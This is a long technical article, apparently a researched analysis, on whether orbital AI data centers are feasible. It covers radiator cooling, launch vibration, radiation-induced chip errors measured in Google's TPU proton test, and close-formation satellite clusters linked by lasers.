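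Heat storage is much less useful in an orbital data center, because chips that run all day leave no time for the storage material to cool. It could still help with short peaks. If the radiators on SpaceX's AI1 could handle only its average of 120 kW, about 90 kg of paraffin would absorb the excess heat from a ten-minute peak at 150 kW.

A panel of only about 0.9 square meters, radiating from both faces at 330 K, would have shed the prototype's full kilowatt continuously. If heat does set the limit, the cause is probably Google's decision to fly early on a ready-made satellite, which Planet had not designed around a data center chip.

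### Testing the cooling before launch

A satellite that stays cool in a laboratory may overheat in space, because the air in the room removes some of its heat. Google therefore tested the prototype in a thermal vacuum chamber, as NPR reported. In a typical test, pumps remove the air and liquid nitrogen chills the walls to nearly −200 °C, so they send back almost no infrared. Heaters or lamps simulate the heat from the Sun and the Earth. Engineers run the satellite at its hottest and coldest expected conditions, wait for the temperatures to settle, and compare them with their computer model's predictions.

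This kind of test is good at finding a badly filled gap between a chip and its plate, which might go unnoticed in air. It is less good at testing heat pipes, because gravity can help or hinder the liquid returning through the wick. Engineers usually keep the pipes level to reduce this effect. A test lasting days or weeks also can't show how a coating will age under years of sunlight. White coatings tend to darken in orbit and absorb more heat, so a radiator that is only just large enough at launch may be too small later.

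Google released a photograph of the prototype's test but does not seem to have published any temperatures. In November 2025 it listed thermal management among the engineering problems still to solve, according to 9to5Google, and Beals discussed the design of cooling systems again in the September 2026 announcement. Google called cooling "a crucial research challenge" and described a system combining pipes and radiators to draw heat away from the chips.

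Beals told NPR that his team is looking for more efficient ways to cool chips. His remark that the radiators are among the prototype's heaviest parts is a little surprising, because the satellite has at most 1 kW of solar power and even a heavy radiator of the size calculated above would weigh only about 10 kg. The rest of the satellite may be light, or Beals may have been including the pipes and plates that bring heat to the radiators. Either way, cooling already makes up a noticeable share of the prototype's weight, even though the prototype has only a tiny fraction of the power Google eventually wants.

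### From one kilowatt to a megawatt

Turyshev calculates that a satellite with one megawatt of computing needs about 2,500 square meters of radiator, or 2.5 square meters per kilowatt. Van Berkel gets 0.94 square meters per kilowatt for a Starlink V2 mini, which he assumes has 40 kW of solar power. With its radiator at 370 K, the satellite would need 38 square meters, counting both sides of the panel.

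Both use the same law, but van Berkel deliberately keeps the calculation simple. He treats the radiator as a perfect emitter and ignores absorbed heat and the difficulty of getting heat to the surface. Adding Turyshev's corrections one at a time closes the gap:

| Assumption added | Area per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Van Berkel's perfect emitter at 370 K | 0.94 m² |
| Radiator at 350 K | 1.18 m² |
| Emissivity of 0.9 | 1.31 m² |
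| Satellite blocks 15% of the radiator's view of space | 1.54 m² |
| Outside heat and the satellite's other equipment | 2.5 m² |

The last step is the largest and depends most on the design. For example, a radiator at 350 K would need 2.5 square meters per kilowatt if the satellite's other equipment added 20% to the heat and each square meter absorbed about 170 watts. A radiator facing the Earth would absorb slightly more than that, so a better position could reduce the area considerably. Turyshev's figure is therefore a more realistic starting point than van Berkel's, but a careful designer could probably improve on it.

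Van Berkel notes that in photographs, the V2 mini's radiators look two to three times smaller than even his simple calculation requires. He suggests that the solar panels may produce less than 40 kW, that some of their power goes into batteries during the day, or that fins enlarge the radiating surface.

The first explanation is probably part of the answer, since Google's researchers put the satellite's solar power at about 28 kW. Fins are a less convincing explanation because, although they work well in air, neighboring fins in a vacuum mostly radiate at each other, and only the heat that escapes past them cools the satellite. An internet satellite also sends some of its power away as radio waves and may rarely run at its maximum. An AI satellite would turn nearly all its power into heat around the clock, so Starlink's small radiators don't show that equally small ones would be enough for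 it.

Van Berkel thinks passive cooling, which needs no pumps, is plausible up to 100 kW. A 100 kW satellite needs 94 square meters of surface by his method and about 250 by Turyshev's. Both seem reasonable compared with the roughly 600 square meters of solar panels on AI1. It is harder to carry 100 kW from a compact rack of chips to the whole radiator without pumps. That would take many heat pipes, and a pumped loop may be lighter.

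### Weight and punctures

Turyshev estimates that a radiator weighs 2 to 10 kg per square meter, including its frame, pipes and protection against punctures. The one-megawatt satellite's radiator would therefore weigh 5 to 25 tons, or 5 to 25 kg per kilowatt. In his design for a 100 kW satellite, the housing for the chips and the equipment that moves their heat add another 300 to 2,000 kg, or 3 to 20 kg per kilowatt. Each extra kilogram per kilowatt adds 1,000 tons per gigawatt of computing.

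Punctures are one reason for the wide range. A tiny piece of debris or a micrometeoroid can pierce a coolant pipe, and the expected number of hits grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. If radiators averaged one puncture a year per 10,000 square meters, a 250-square-meter radiator would have an 88% chance of getting through five years without one, while a 2,500-square-meter radiator would have only a 29% chance. With a single coolant loop, one puncture could disable the whole satellite. Turyshev therefore expects large radiators to consist of separate sections that the satellite can shut off individually, which requires more valves, sensors and pipes.

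Using many small satellites, as Google prefers, would limit the damage from each puncture, but a cluster with the same total radiator area would still be punctured as often. A hotter radiator could be smaller, which would reduce both weight and punctures. Going from 350 K to 400 K would cut its area by about 40%, and by more if it absorbs significant heat from outside, but few chips could tolerate running that hot.

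### Whether heat is a barrier

It is physically possible for a satellite to cool its chips continuously. The International Space Station has shed tens of kilowatts of heat for years, using pumped ammonia and large radiators. If a satellite gets all its energy from sunlight, its chips also can't give off more energy than its solar panels have absorbed.

Suppose a solar panel absorbs 90% of the light that falls on it, including 22% that it turns into electricity. It already has to shed the remaining 68%, or 925 watts per square meter, as heat, which is more than three times the power it sends to the chips. Radiating from both faces and absorbing a little infrared from the Earth, the panel would settle at about 44 °C. If the satellite also spread all the chips' heat evenly across the panel, it would warm to about 65 °C. A chip 30 °C hotter than the panel would be at 95 °C, almost exactly the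 operating temperature Musk gives, and the satellite would need no separate radiator.

Google has patented a satellite module that places an AI chip right next to a solar panel and uses heat pipes to move the waste heat away, according to Nebula's *Google patents satellite module with built-in AI chip and solar cooling*. Companies patent many designs they never build, so the patent is only a hint about later satellites. The layout would shorten the path the heat travels, but it would also spread the chips out, and solar cells produce less electricity when hot. Heat pipes running across the whole panel could weigh as much as the radiator they replaced.

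Cooling therefore adds mass, and it could add enough to decide whether some designs are worth building. SpaceX's figures for AI1 imply that the whole satellite will weigh about 1.7 tons. Turyshev estimates that 120 kW of computing needs 300 square meters of radiator, which would weigh between 600 kg and 3 tons. A 600 kg radiator would leave a little over a ton for the chips, solar panels, batteries and everything else, while a 3-ton radiator would outweigh the whole satellite. SpaceX can reduce the area by running the radiator hotter or keeping it edge-on to the Earth, but it will still need panels that weigh much closer to 2 kg per square meter than to 10 and can survive five years of debris.

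## Can the chips survive launch and radiation?

A rocket takes about ten minutes to reach low Earth orbit and shakes its cargo hard on the way. A satellite accelerates at up to 10 g, ten times the gravity on the ground, while individual parts such as the TPUs can reach 50 to 100 g, according to Rojas, who draws on Google's September announcement.

Resonance can make the parts shake more violently than the satellite itself. A circuit board is a thin plate held at its edges. If the rocket shakes it near its natural frequency, the middle swings much farther than the frame. At an acceleration of 100 g, a half-kilogram heatsink pulls on its mountings as hard as a 50 kg weight would on the ground.

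### What can break during launch

A large AI chip is a package containing a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of memory beside it. Tiny bumps of solder connect the package to the circuit board. When launch vibration bends the board, the stiff package can't bend with it, so the solder takes the strain, especially at the corners. At 100 vibrations a second, ten minutes of launch bends the board 60,000 times, which can crack a joint that would easily survive one bend. A partly cracked joint may work at first and fail months later, after the chip has warmed and cooled many times. Vibration can also shift the heatsink slightly, opening a gap that leaves the chip poorly cooled.

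Engineers usually shake a satellite gently before and after the main run of a vibration test like Google's. If its natural frequencies have changed between the two gentle runs, something has probably loosened or cracked. Google does not seem to have published the strength of the shaking or the results.

Even if all four TPUs survived the real launch, and not just the one that wrote the haiku, that would be weak evidence about how many chips in a large fleet would survive. If each chip had a 20% chance of breaking during launch, all four would still survive 41% of the time.

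Launch is still an easier problem than radiation. Engineers can reproduce launch vibration repeatedly on the ground, stiffen a board that bends too much, and find most of the damage soon after the satellite reaches orbit. Radiation continues for the whole mission and is much harder to reproduce in tests.

### Slow damage and sudden errors

Radiation wears a chip out gradually and also causes sudden errors. The wear depends mostly on the total ionizing dose, the energy the chip has absorbed from radiation over its life. Engineers measure it in rad (one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram). Passing particles leave electric charge in the chip's insulating layers. As the charge builds up, transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip stops working. Particles also knock atoms in the silicon out of place (displacement damage).

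A single particle can cause a sudden error by leaving a trail of loose charge through the silicon. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. In logic circuits, the charge produces a brief false pulse that can lead to a wrong result. The high clock speeds and low voltages of AI chips make these pulses more of a problem, according to *Safe-NEureka* (2026). A particle can also cause latchup, in which a large current flows through a path that should not conduct. Latchup can destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

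The rate of bit flips depends heavily on the orbit and the type of chip. *Safe-NEureka* cites a commercial memory chip that would have 4.66 flips per billion bits per day in geostationary orbit. A gigabyte of that memory would have about 40 flips a day.

Memory chips in data centers store extra bits, called an error-correcting code, which let the hardware repair a single wrong bit and usually detect several. Errors in stacked memory are harder to correct because one particle tends to flip a cluster of neighboring cells, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026). If two of those cells belong to the same protected group of bits, the code may be able to detect the error but not correct it.

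Spacecraft designers have traditionally used radiation-hardened chips. NASA is testing a new processor made to survive deep space, according to JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026), and van Berkel notes that Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two commercial chips. But hardened chips cost more, run slower and are several manufacturing generations behind. Van Berkel rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit, which seems right for the AI chips themselves. Hardened chips may still suit the small computers that control the satellite, because those need little speed and could end the mission if they crash.

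### Shielding and the expected dose

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that Google's chips would sit behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum. With that shielding, standard software for modeling space radiation estimates a dose of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. Van Berkel writes that Google's team observed the yearly dose, but the figure comes from the model. Beam tests on the ground, which measure how much radiation a chip tolerates, can't show how much it will receive in orbit.

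Aluminum shielding 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a box of it the size of a standard server rack would weigh around 250 kg. For a rack using 120 kW, that is about 2 kg per kilowatt, which is noticeable next to the 14.3 kg per kilowatt that SpaceX gives for the whole of AI1. The added weight could be smaller, since the satellite's frame and other equipment also block radiation.

### The test in Davis

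Google tested its Trillium TPU at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis. A cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, produced a beam of 67-million-electronvolt (MeV) protons. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover both the logic chip and its memory stacks.

The engineers kept the TPU in ordinary server hardware with its heatsinks attached so it could run at full power. The main heatsink on top would have blocked the proton beam, so they aimed it from below. The protons passed through about 1 mm of aluminum, a smaller heatsink, and the circuit board before reaching the silicon.

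The beam's strength ranged from 2 rad a minute, which took 75 minutes to deliver a year's dose, to 1,000 rad a minute, which could deliver the five-year dose in 45 seconds. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests or a complete AI model. The memory tests recorded each error and continued. The arithmetic tests and the AI model stopped at the first serious error, so the engineers could determine how much radiation it had taken to cause one.

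The memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. It began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, nearly three times what Google expects over five years. The team took a single chip up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose it tried and equal to a century of exposure in the planned orbit. The other tests kept working up to that dose, and the team found no permanent failure from accumulated radiation.

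Beals called the TPUs "surprisingly radiation-hard", which is a fair description of their resistance to slow damage, but less so of their resistance to sudden errors. Even if the true dose were twice the estimate, the memory would take more than six years to reach 2,000 rad.

### How often a chip goes wrong

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues express each error rate as the average dose between events. Dividing the yearly dose of 150 rad by that figure gives the number of events a year. The last column of the table assumes that every chip runs nonstop and that each host computer serves four TPUs.

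| Event | Dose per event | Events a year | Time between events with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | 8.8 per chip | 6 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip | 15 minutes |
| Host crash | 450 rad (processor), 400 rad (memory) | 0.7 per host | 5 hours |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per chip | 29 hours |

The dose for silent corruption ranged from 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the program, and was 17 rad for a typical AI model. The memory figure is an average over 203 errors, so chance should make it wrong by only about 10%. The TPU crash rate is probably much less certain because a chip that absorbed the full 15,000 rad would have crashed only about three times.

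The host crashes more than twenty times as often as a TPU, and when it crashes, all the TPUs it manages stop. Heavier shielding for the host could therefore prevent more crashes than heavier shielding for the TPUs.

Google's paper gives a silent error rate of about 1 per 3 million inferences. At 8.8 errors a year, a chip makes one error every 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days. If it runs one inference a second, that is one error per 3.6 million inferences. The published rate is slightly cautious because it matches the program with an error every 14.4 rad, which works out to one error per almost exactly 3 million inferences.

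However, this rate applies only to answers that take one chip one second. A model that runs on eight chips for an hour to solve a difficult problem uses 28,800 chip-seconds, and the chance of a silent error is about 1 in 120. Many of those errors would probably change nothing important, and a user could often run the task again. But AI models now often work for hours, so the risk for some of the most valuable work would be higher than Google's figure suggests.

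### Why ten thousand chips are a harder problem

A fleet of 10,000 chips running nonstop would have about 240 silent errors a day. If the fleet were running inference, these errors would affect only a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of daily answers.

During training, all 10,000 chips work on the same model. At each step, they combine the adjustments they calculate, so a wrong number from one chip can reach every copy of the model. This could happen almost 22,000 times in a three-month run.

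The harm an error does depends on which bits it changes. In the 16-bit number format that TPUs commonly use, changing the last bit of 0.5 gives 0.504, which would hardly affect training because the process already involves many small inaccuracies. Changing one of the leading bits can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits, which could ruin the model if it reached the parameters.

Real faults often change more than one bit. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), researchers spent more than three million simulator hours introducing faults into the individual logic gates of a GPU. The corrupted results included infinities, zeros and values that were not numbers, and of the results with flipped bits, most had more than one. *Safe-NEureka* points out that a fault in a shared part of an accelerator, such as the scheduler that assigns work, can also spread to many of its processing units.

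This helps because software can check for infinities and invalid numbers with very little computation. A zero or a slightly wrong value is much harder to find. An operator could run the same calculation on two chips and compare the answers, but doing this for everything would double the computing required. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) instead recommends layers of protection: correcting errors in memory, duplicating only the critical calculations, checking the output, and saving progress regularly.

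Uncorrectable memory errors are less dangerous than silent ones because the hardware reports them, but they stop the job. At the measured rate, a training run on 10,000 chips would stop every 15 minutes. On the ground, Meta had 466 failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, which is equivalent to one every 4.6 hours on 10,000 chips. Radiation would therefore interrupt an orbital run about 18 times as often as failures of all kinds interrupted Meta's. Silent errors also occur in ordinary data centers, so some of the methods for handling them will exist even if no one trains models in orbit.

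The errors would also come in bursts. Much of the radiation in low Earth orbit comes from protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites encounter most of them in the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the radiation belt dips closest to the ground. All the satellites in a cluster like Google's would enter it together. If they received nine-tenths of their dose in a tenth of the time, 10,000 chips would have a silent error every 40 seconds in the anomaly and one every 54 minutes elsewhere. An operator could double-check calculations or pause training during those passes, which would take up far less computing time than duplicating every calculation all the time.

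### What the beam could not imitate

Protons in orbit have a wide range of energies, and many that get through thick shielding have far more than the 67 MeV used in Google's test. Faster protons deposit less energy in silicon. One with 200 MeV deposits less than half as much as one with 67 MeV, so it takes more than twice as many to deliver the same dose. If protons at both energies are about equally likely to cause an error, errors per rad would more than double. The protons in Google's test had also slowed down by the time they reached the chip, which widens the difference. Google's estimated error rates could therefore be too low by a factor of two or more, even if its estimate of the yearly dose is correct.

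A larger gap is that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report no heavy-ion test, only the proton test, though they include cosmic rays in their description of the environment. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system include nuclei as heavy as iron, which ionizes silicon nearly 700 times as densely as a proton at the same speed. Heavy ions are rare and add little to the total dose, but a single one can flip many bits or cause latchup in a chip that tolerates protons well. Ten millimeters of aluminum stops few of them. Earth's magnetic field also gives less protection near the poles, and a sun-synchronous satellite passes close to them on every orbit.

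Test results also depend on how fast the dose is delivered. Some of the charge trapped in a chip leaks away over weeks or months, so a slow dose may do less damage than a fast one. But certain components, especially in power supplies, degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly, and a TPU that survives 15,000 rad still can't run if its voltage regulator fails.

Chips from different production batches can also vary, and the paper does not give the number of TPUs tested. A company planning to launch thousands would normally test samples from several batches and would have to retest each new TPU generation.

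### What a year in orbit can show

The radiation tests in orbit had not yet happened as of November 1, according to Stanciuc. If the modeled dose is right, the prototype's chips will absorb far less radiation in a year than the 2,000 rad at which the memory began to behave irregularly, so Google should see no gradual damage to its TPUs. Such damage would suggest that the dose was much higher than expected or that the beam test had missed something.

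A small radiation sensor on the satellite would measure the actual dose, which could then be compared with the modeled one. This might be the most useful radiation measurement of the flight, since all of Google's yearly error rates depend on the modeled dose. It is unclear whether the prototype carries a sensor. The result would depend on the prototype's shielding and altitude, and the altitude could be higher than in Google's design.

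Four TPUs running nonstop would have about 35 silent errors in a year, enough to measure the error rate to within roughly a third. Over the prototype's actual running time, they would be expected to have only about two. If Google found none, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was less than twice the predicted rate.

Google could observe more radiation errors in the same running time by scheduling the prototype's runs during passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly, which last roughly as long as a run. One chip could then receive most of the year's dose while switched on, and the expected number of silent errors would rise from two toward nine.

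The flight is much less useful for measuring the risk of latchup. If heavy ions destroyed each running chip after ten years on average, an orbital data center would lose 39% of its chips within five years. The prototype's chips will run for a combined fifth of a year or so, which leaves only a 2% chance of even one such failure. A few days of testing in a heavy-ion beam would give Google a far better idea of the risk.

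### Results from other AI chips

Starcloud's H100 has been in orbit longer than Google's TPUs. It launched on November 2, 2025, aboard a satellite about the size and weight of a dorm-room refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Starcloud says that in December the satellite became the first spacecraft to train a language model, a very small one called nanoGPT.

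Starcloud's training run shows that its H100 survived launch and at least a month in orbit, but it is weak evidence on whether radiation would disrupt serious training. At the error rate Google measured for its TPU, one chip would have only about a 2% chance of a silent error in a full day of training. Error counts would be more informative than the run, but Starcloud does not seem to have published any.

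Kepler Communications, a satellite data-relay company, has many more AI processors in orbit. In March 2026 it put 40 of Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules into service across 10 satellites, according to the research firm Sacra. These are small computers for robots and other devices, with much less computing power than an H100 or a TPU. By early December they had probably accumulated close to 30 years of combined time in orbit, compared with the four chip-years the prototype will reach if it lasts until October 2027. Kepler could use the modules to measure an error rate much more precisely if it kept them running computations and recorded the errors, but no such results seem to be public. Any results would also apply only loosely to TPUs, which have a different design and use stacked memory.

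## Can satellites fly in close formation, joined by lasers?

Even if TPUs survive for years in orbit, chips on different satellites can share a job only if the satellites exchange data quickly. Current commercial laser links for satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Google wants about 10 terabits per second (Tbps), at least 100 times as much, and plans to reach it by flying the satellites very close together.

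### One large structure or many satellites

Starcloud has proposed mounting all the solar panels and computers on a single structure, where ordinary cables could connect the chips. The structure would be too big for any existing or planned rocket, so it would have to be assembled in orbit. It would also need extra material to stiffen its frame, because a long beam tends to buckle when a thruster pushes on its end. Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, add that a very large spacecraft is hard to turn and heats unevenly.

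Debris is another drawback. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) concludes that fragments larger than a few centimeters would severely damage the panels and computers of a structure kilometers across. The structure could not easily dodge them, so it would have to keep working with holes in it.

Google's approach avoids assembling a single structure in orbit, and a factory could mass-produce the satellites. But each satellite needs its own thrusters, control computer and radio, which the parts of a single structure would share. Lasers also have to replace the cables, and nothing physically holds the satellites apart.

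Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*. They would hang about a thousand small computing units, each with 2 kW of solar power, on a vertical chain roughly 5 km long. Gravity is slightly stronger at the lower end, while the upper end tends to swing outward, so the chain stays taut. A taut tether can't buckle, which saves weight. Optical fibers inside the tether would carry the data.

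Bargatin and colleagues argue that swarms of free-flying satellites are harder to steer and remove from orbit, and that millions of them could overwhelm the controllers who prevent collisions. This objection applies more strongly to SpaceX's million satellites than to a cluster of 81. Debris can cut the chain, so the design uses three parallel tethers, with an engine at each end to bring down the pieces if all three break. Its designers intend the chain only for inference, so it is not a direct substitute for a cluster meant to train models.

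### How much light reaches the next satellite

A laser beam spreads as it travels. If it leaves a telescope 10 cm wide, Google's infrared beam has a radius of at least 95 m after 5,000 km, a typical distance for existing links. A second 10 cm telescope catches less than a millionth of the light. The received power follows the Friis formula:

P_R = P_T × G_T × G_R × (λ / 4πd)² × L

P_T is the transmitted power, 5 watts in Google's example. G_T and G_R are the gains of the two telescopes, about 32 billion each. Gain measures how strongly a telescope concentrates light in one direction. The wavelength λ is 1.55 micrometers, d is the distance, and L allows for the loss of half the light in the equipment. At 5,000 km, the received power is 1.6 microwatts (µW). Because the distance is squared, halving it quadruples the received power.

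Existing links work with about that much light, but the faster transceivers in data centers need more. The transceivers Google has in mind each send 400 Gbps on one wavelength. With dense wavelength-division multiplexing, a telescope can send 24 slightly different wavelengths at once, so the link would carry 9.6 Tbps. Each wavelength needs about 10 µW, so all 24 need about 240 µW, which is 150 times as much as arrives over 5,000 km.

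To receive 150 times the power, the satellites have to be about 12 times closer, or roughly 400 km apart. Google gives a limit of about 300 km, which leaves some margin. This requirement explains why the satellites can't be thousands of kilometers apart, but not why Google wants them within a few hundred meters of each other.

### Several beams through one opening

The shorter distance makes room for more beams. Over a few kilometers, a telescope can focus its beam so that it stays narrow all the way to the receiver. The longest distance at which this works is

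d = πa² / λ

where a is the radius of the beam at the telescope. A beam 10 cm wide works up to about 5 km. Halving the width cuts the distance to a quarter, but four of the narrower beams fit in the space of the original one.

| Distance | Width of each beam | Beams in a 10 cm opening | Total data rate | Pointing error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 cm | 1 | 9.6 Tbps | 1 microradian |
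| 1.25 km | 5 cm | 4 | 38.4 Tbps | 2 microradians |
| 0.32 km | 2.5 cm | 16 | 153.6 Tbps | 4 microradians |

The data rates assume every beam carries all 24 channels. The last column uses Google's rule that the beam may wander by up to a tenth of its radius. A microradian is a millionth of a radian, the angle a millimeter covers from one kilometer away. Shorter links tolerate a larger angle, even though their beams are narrower.

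Beals wrote in November 2025 that the links needed "thousands of times" the usual received power and that the satellites had to be "kilometers or less" apart. The power figure fits a link with 16 beams, which would need about 2,400 times the power in the 5,000 km example, compared with 150 times for a single beam.

Running all those beams would also take a lot of electricity. A 400 Gbps transceiver of this kind uses roughly 20 watts, so 16 full beams would need nearly 8 kW at each end of the link. A satellite with four such links would use more power than a Starlink v2 mini's panels produce. Google would probably fill only some of the channels, depending on how much data the chips must exchange during training.

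### What the bench test left out

Google has built a laboratory version of the link from off-the-shelf parts. A single pair of transceivers sent 800 Gbps each way across a short open path. That is eight times the speed of Starlink's laser links, but a twelfth of the speed Google wants from one beam. The test supports the idea that data center transceivers can work without fiber between them. Google does not report a test with all 24 wavelengths or with several beams side by side.

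Satellites also shake, whereas both ends of a laboratory link can be kept still. The spinning reaction wheels that turn a satellite vibrate slightly, and tiny meteoroids can jolt it. According to *Annular beams for reliable intersatellite optical communications* (2026), some of this jitter remains even when the terminal actively tracks its target, and it makes the received power fluctuate. Slower errors come from imperfect calibration and from parts that shift as they warm and cool, according to *Analytical Channel Modeling and Stability Aware Optimization of Optical Inter Satellite Links* (2026).

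Neighboring satellites in Google's cluster would also move sideways relative to each other at about 11 cm per second. With beams 2.5 cm wide, a telescope that stopped tracking would exceed the allowed error in about 12 milliseconds. The motion is smooth and predictable, so following it should be easier than canceling the vibration.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the pointing manageable because commercial terminals already achieve one microradian. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) warns that over hundreds to thousands of kilometers, microradian-scale errors make the beam miss completely. By Google's figures, though, an error of one microradian over 5,000 km moves the beam only 5 m. The beam's radius is 95 m, so it would take an error of about 19 microradians to miss.

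A short link also delivers more light than the receiver needs. At a few hundred meters, nearly all of a 5-watt beam could reach the other telescope, and even if the equipment lost half of it, the receiver would get 10,000 times the 240 µW it needs. Google could widen a single beam so that small pointing errors mattered less. *Annular beams* proposes a similar trade, giving up peak power for a steadier signal. Widening would be harder with 16 beams side by side, because each beam would spill into the neighboring receivers. Google's receivers can reject much of the stray light, but not necessarily all.

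### Why satellites circle one another without thrust

Two satellites flying close together usually drift apart, because a satellite in a slightly lower orbit goes around faster and pulls ahead. To stay together, they must take the same time to complete an orbit, so their orbits must have the same average size.

Two orbits of the same average size can still have different shapes. Suppose one satellite follows a perfect circle and the other a very slightly stretched orbit. The second satellite dips below the circle, speeds up and moves ahead, then rises above it, slows down and falls behind. Seen from the first satellite, it travels around a small ellipse once per orbit, without using its thrusters.

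The Clohessy–Wiltshire–Hill equations describe this motion. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) gives them in their simplest form, with x as height above the first satellite, y as distance ahead of it and z as distance to the side:

- ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x
- ÿ = −2nẋ
- z̈ = −n²z

One dot means speed, two dots mean acceleration, and n is the rate at which the first satellite orbits the Earth. At 650 km, an orbit takes about 98 minutes, so n is about 0.00107 radians per second. The terms that multiply n by a speed arise because the coordinates turn with the orbit. The term 3n²x arises because gravity weakens with height.

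If the orbits take the same time, one solution is

x = ρ cos(nt), y = −2ρ sin(nt)

The satellite moves up and down by ρ and forward and back by 2ρ, so the ellipse is always twice as long as it is high. *Suboptimal Formation Reconfiguration of Satellites Under Input Directional Constraints* (2026) derives the same ratio and the condition that keeps the path closed. The third equation is independent of the other two, so the satellite can also swing from side to side once per orbit.

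### The 81-satellite cluster

Google's illustrative cluster has a radius of 1 km and consists of 81 satellites following ellipses of this kind around a common center, at an average altitude of 650 km. The outermost satellites rise and dip by 500 m, a tiny change to an orbit more than 14,000 km across. Close neighbors are between about 100 and 200 m apart, and the distance between them grows and shrinks twice per orbit.

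All 81 stay in the same orbital plane. In a dawn-dusk orbit this plane roughly faces the Sun, so no satellite shades another.

Because of the ellipses, a satellite's neighbor swings only about 20 degrees to either side of a fixed direction relative to the stars. A satellite that keeps facing the Sun can therefore use telescopes mounted in fixed positions, with a modest range of movement. However, a radiator can be smaller if it stays edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth, which requires the satellite to turn once per orbit. Its neighbors then appear to go all the way around it. Google may have to choose between simpler lasers and a smaller radiator.

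### The Earth's bulge and the fuel it costs

The simple equations treat the Earth as a perfect sphere, but it bulges at the equator. The bulge keeps the orbit facing the Sun. It also pulls slightly differently on satellites at different places in the cluster, which gradually distorts the formation.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that changing the shape of the ellipses from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 would remove most of this distortion. An outermost satellite would rise and dip by less than 2 m more. Correcting the remaining drift would take less than 3 m/s of thrust a year for each kilometer between the satellite and the center. Over five years, a satellite at the edge would need at most 15 m/s, which an efficient ion thruster could provide with fuel weighing about 0.1% of the satellite.

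Other disturbances would add to this, but the total should stay small. *PaddleSat Optical Charging Station in Space* (2025), a proposal for a satellite that beams power to another 100 to 500 m away, allows 1 to 10 m/s of velocity change a year to deal with drag, Earth's equatorial bulge and navigation errors, and to avoid collisions.

Precision is a harder problem than fuel. The *PaddleSat* proposal gives the speed at which two satellites drift apart when their orbits differ in size by Δa:

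v ≈ (3/2) × n × Δa

At 650 km, a one-meter difference in average altitude between two satellites' orbits makes one drift about 140 m a day relative to the other, enough to carry it to its neighbor's position. An error of half a millimeter per second in forward speed can cause that difference. The satellites therefore have to measure and correct their positions constantly.

Google proposes to plan these corrections with the methods it uses to train AI models. Software would simulate the whole cluster, calculate how each thruster firing affects the distances between satellites, and adjust the plan to keep them in good positions. The simulation has to be very accurate because any force it omits causes unexpected drift, which takes extra fuel to correct.

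Satellites could also push and pull on one another with magnetic coils, which use electricity instead of fuel. *Power-Efficiency and Scalability Analysis of Magnetically-Actuated Satellite Swarms via Convex Optimization* (2026) studies such swarms, starting from paths that stay stable despite Earth's equatorial bulge. But the force between two coils falls with roughly the fourth power of the distance, so the method suits satellites a few meters apart much better than Google's more widely spaced ones.

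### Packing the satellites more tightly

Pénot and Balakrishnan fit 367 satellites into the same 1 km radius, with the same 100 m minimum distance between them. They add a sideways swing √3 times as large as the up-and-down motion, which tilts each ellipse by 60 degrees and makes it a circle. The cluster then rotates like a solid disk once per orbit.

About half of the improvement comes from filling a circle instead of an ellipse with half its area. Much of the rest comes from keeping the distances between satellites constant. In Google's pattern, satellites need gaps of 200 m at some points so that they still have 100 m at others. In a disk, the gaps stay the same, and every laser path that is clear at the start stays clear.

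The tilt makes the satellites appear closer together from the Sun, so they begin to shade one another if they are more than 38 m across, compared with 100 m in Google's pattern. A Starlink v2 mini, about 30 m across, would fit, but SpaceX's 70-meter AI1 would need wider spacing.

Pénot and Balakrishnan also design a cluster that fills a sphere. It holds only 264 satellites at Google's dimensions, but it holds more than the disk once the radius exceeds 13.5 times the minimum spacing. At a radius of 2 km, their formulas give about 2,100 satellites for the sphere and about 1,450 for the disk. Shading is a much bigger problem in the sphere, where it starts with satellites only 6 m across.

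These designs assume a perfectly round Earth and no drag or failures. Earth's equatorial bulge turns orbits with slightly different tilts at different rates, so the disk would need more correction than Google's flat cluster. The worst-placed satellites at the edge would have to change velocity by around 40 m/s a year to cancel this effect, more than ten times Google's figure. An ion thruster could still manage that, but 367 satellites is better treated as an upper limit.

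### When one satellite stops responding

A cluster is safe as long as every satellite can steer. A satellite that loses control keeps following its ellipse at first, then starts to drift. The air at 650 km is extremely thin, but it can cause this drift quickly. A working satellite has little drag because its panels face the Sun and are therefore edge-on to its direction of travel. If it starts to tumble, its panels catch much more air.

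In air of average density for that altitude, the extra drag would move a satellite with the mass and panels of a Starlink v2 mini about 100 m ahead in roughly four hours, while lowering it by only about 9 m. Air density varies greatly with the Sun's activity, so the time could be several times shorter or longer.

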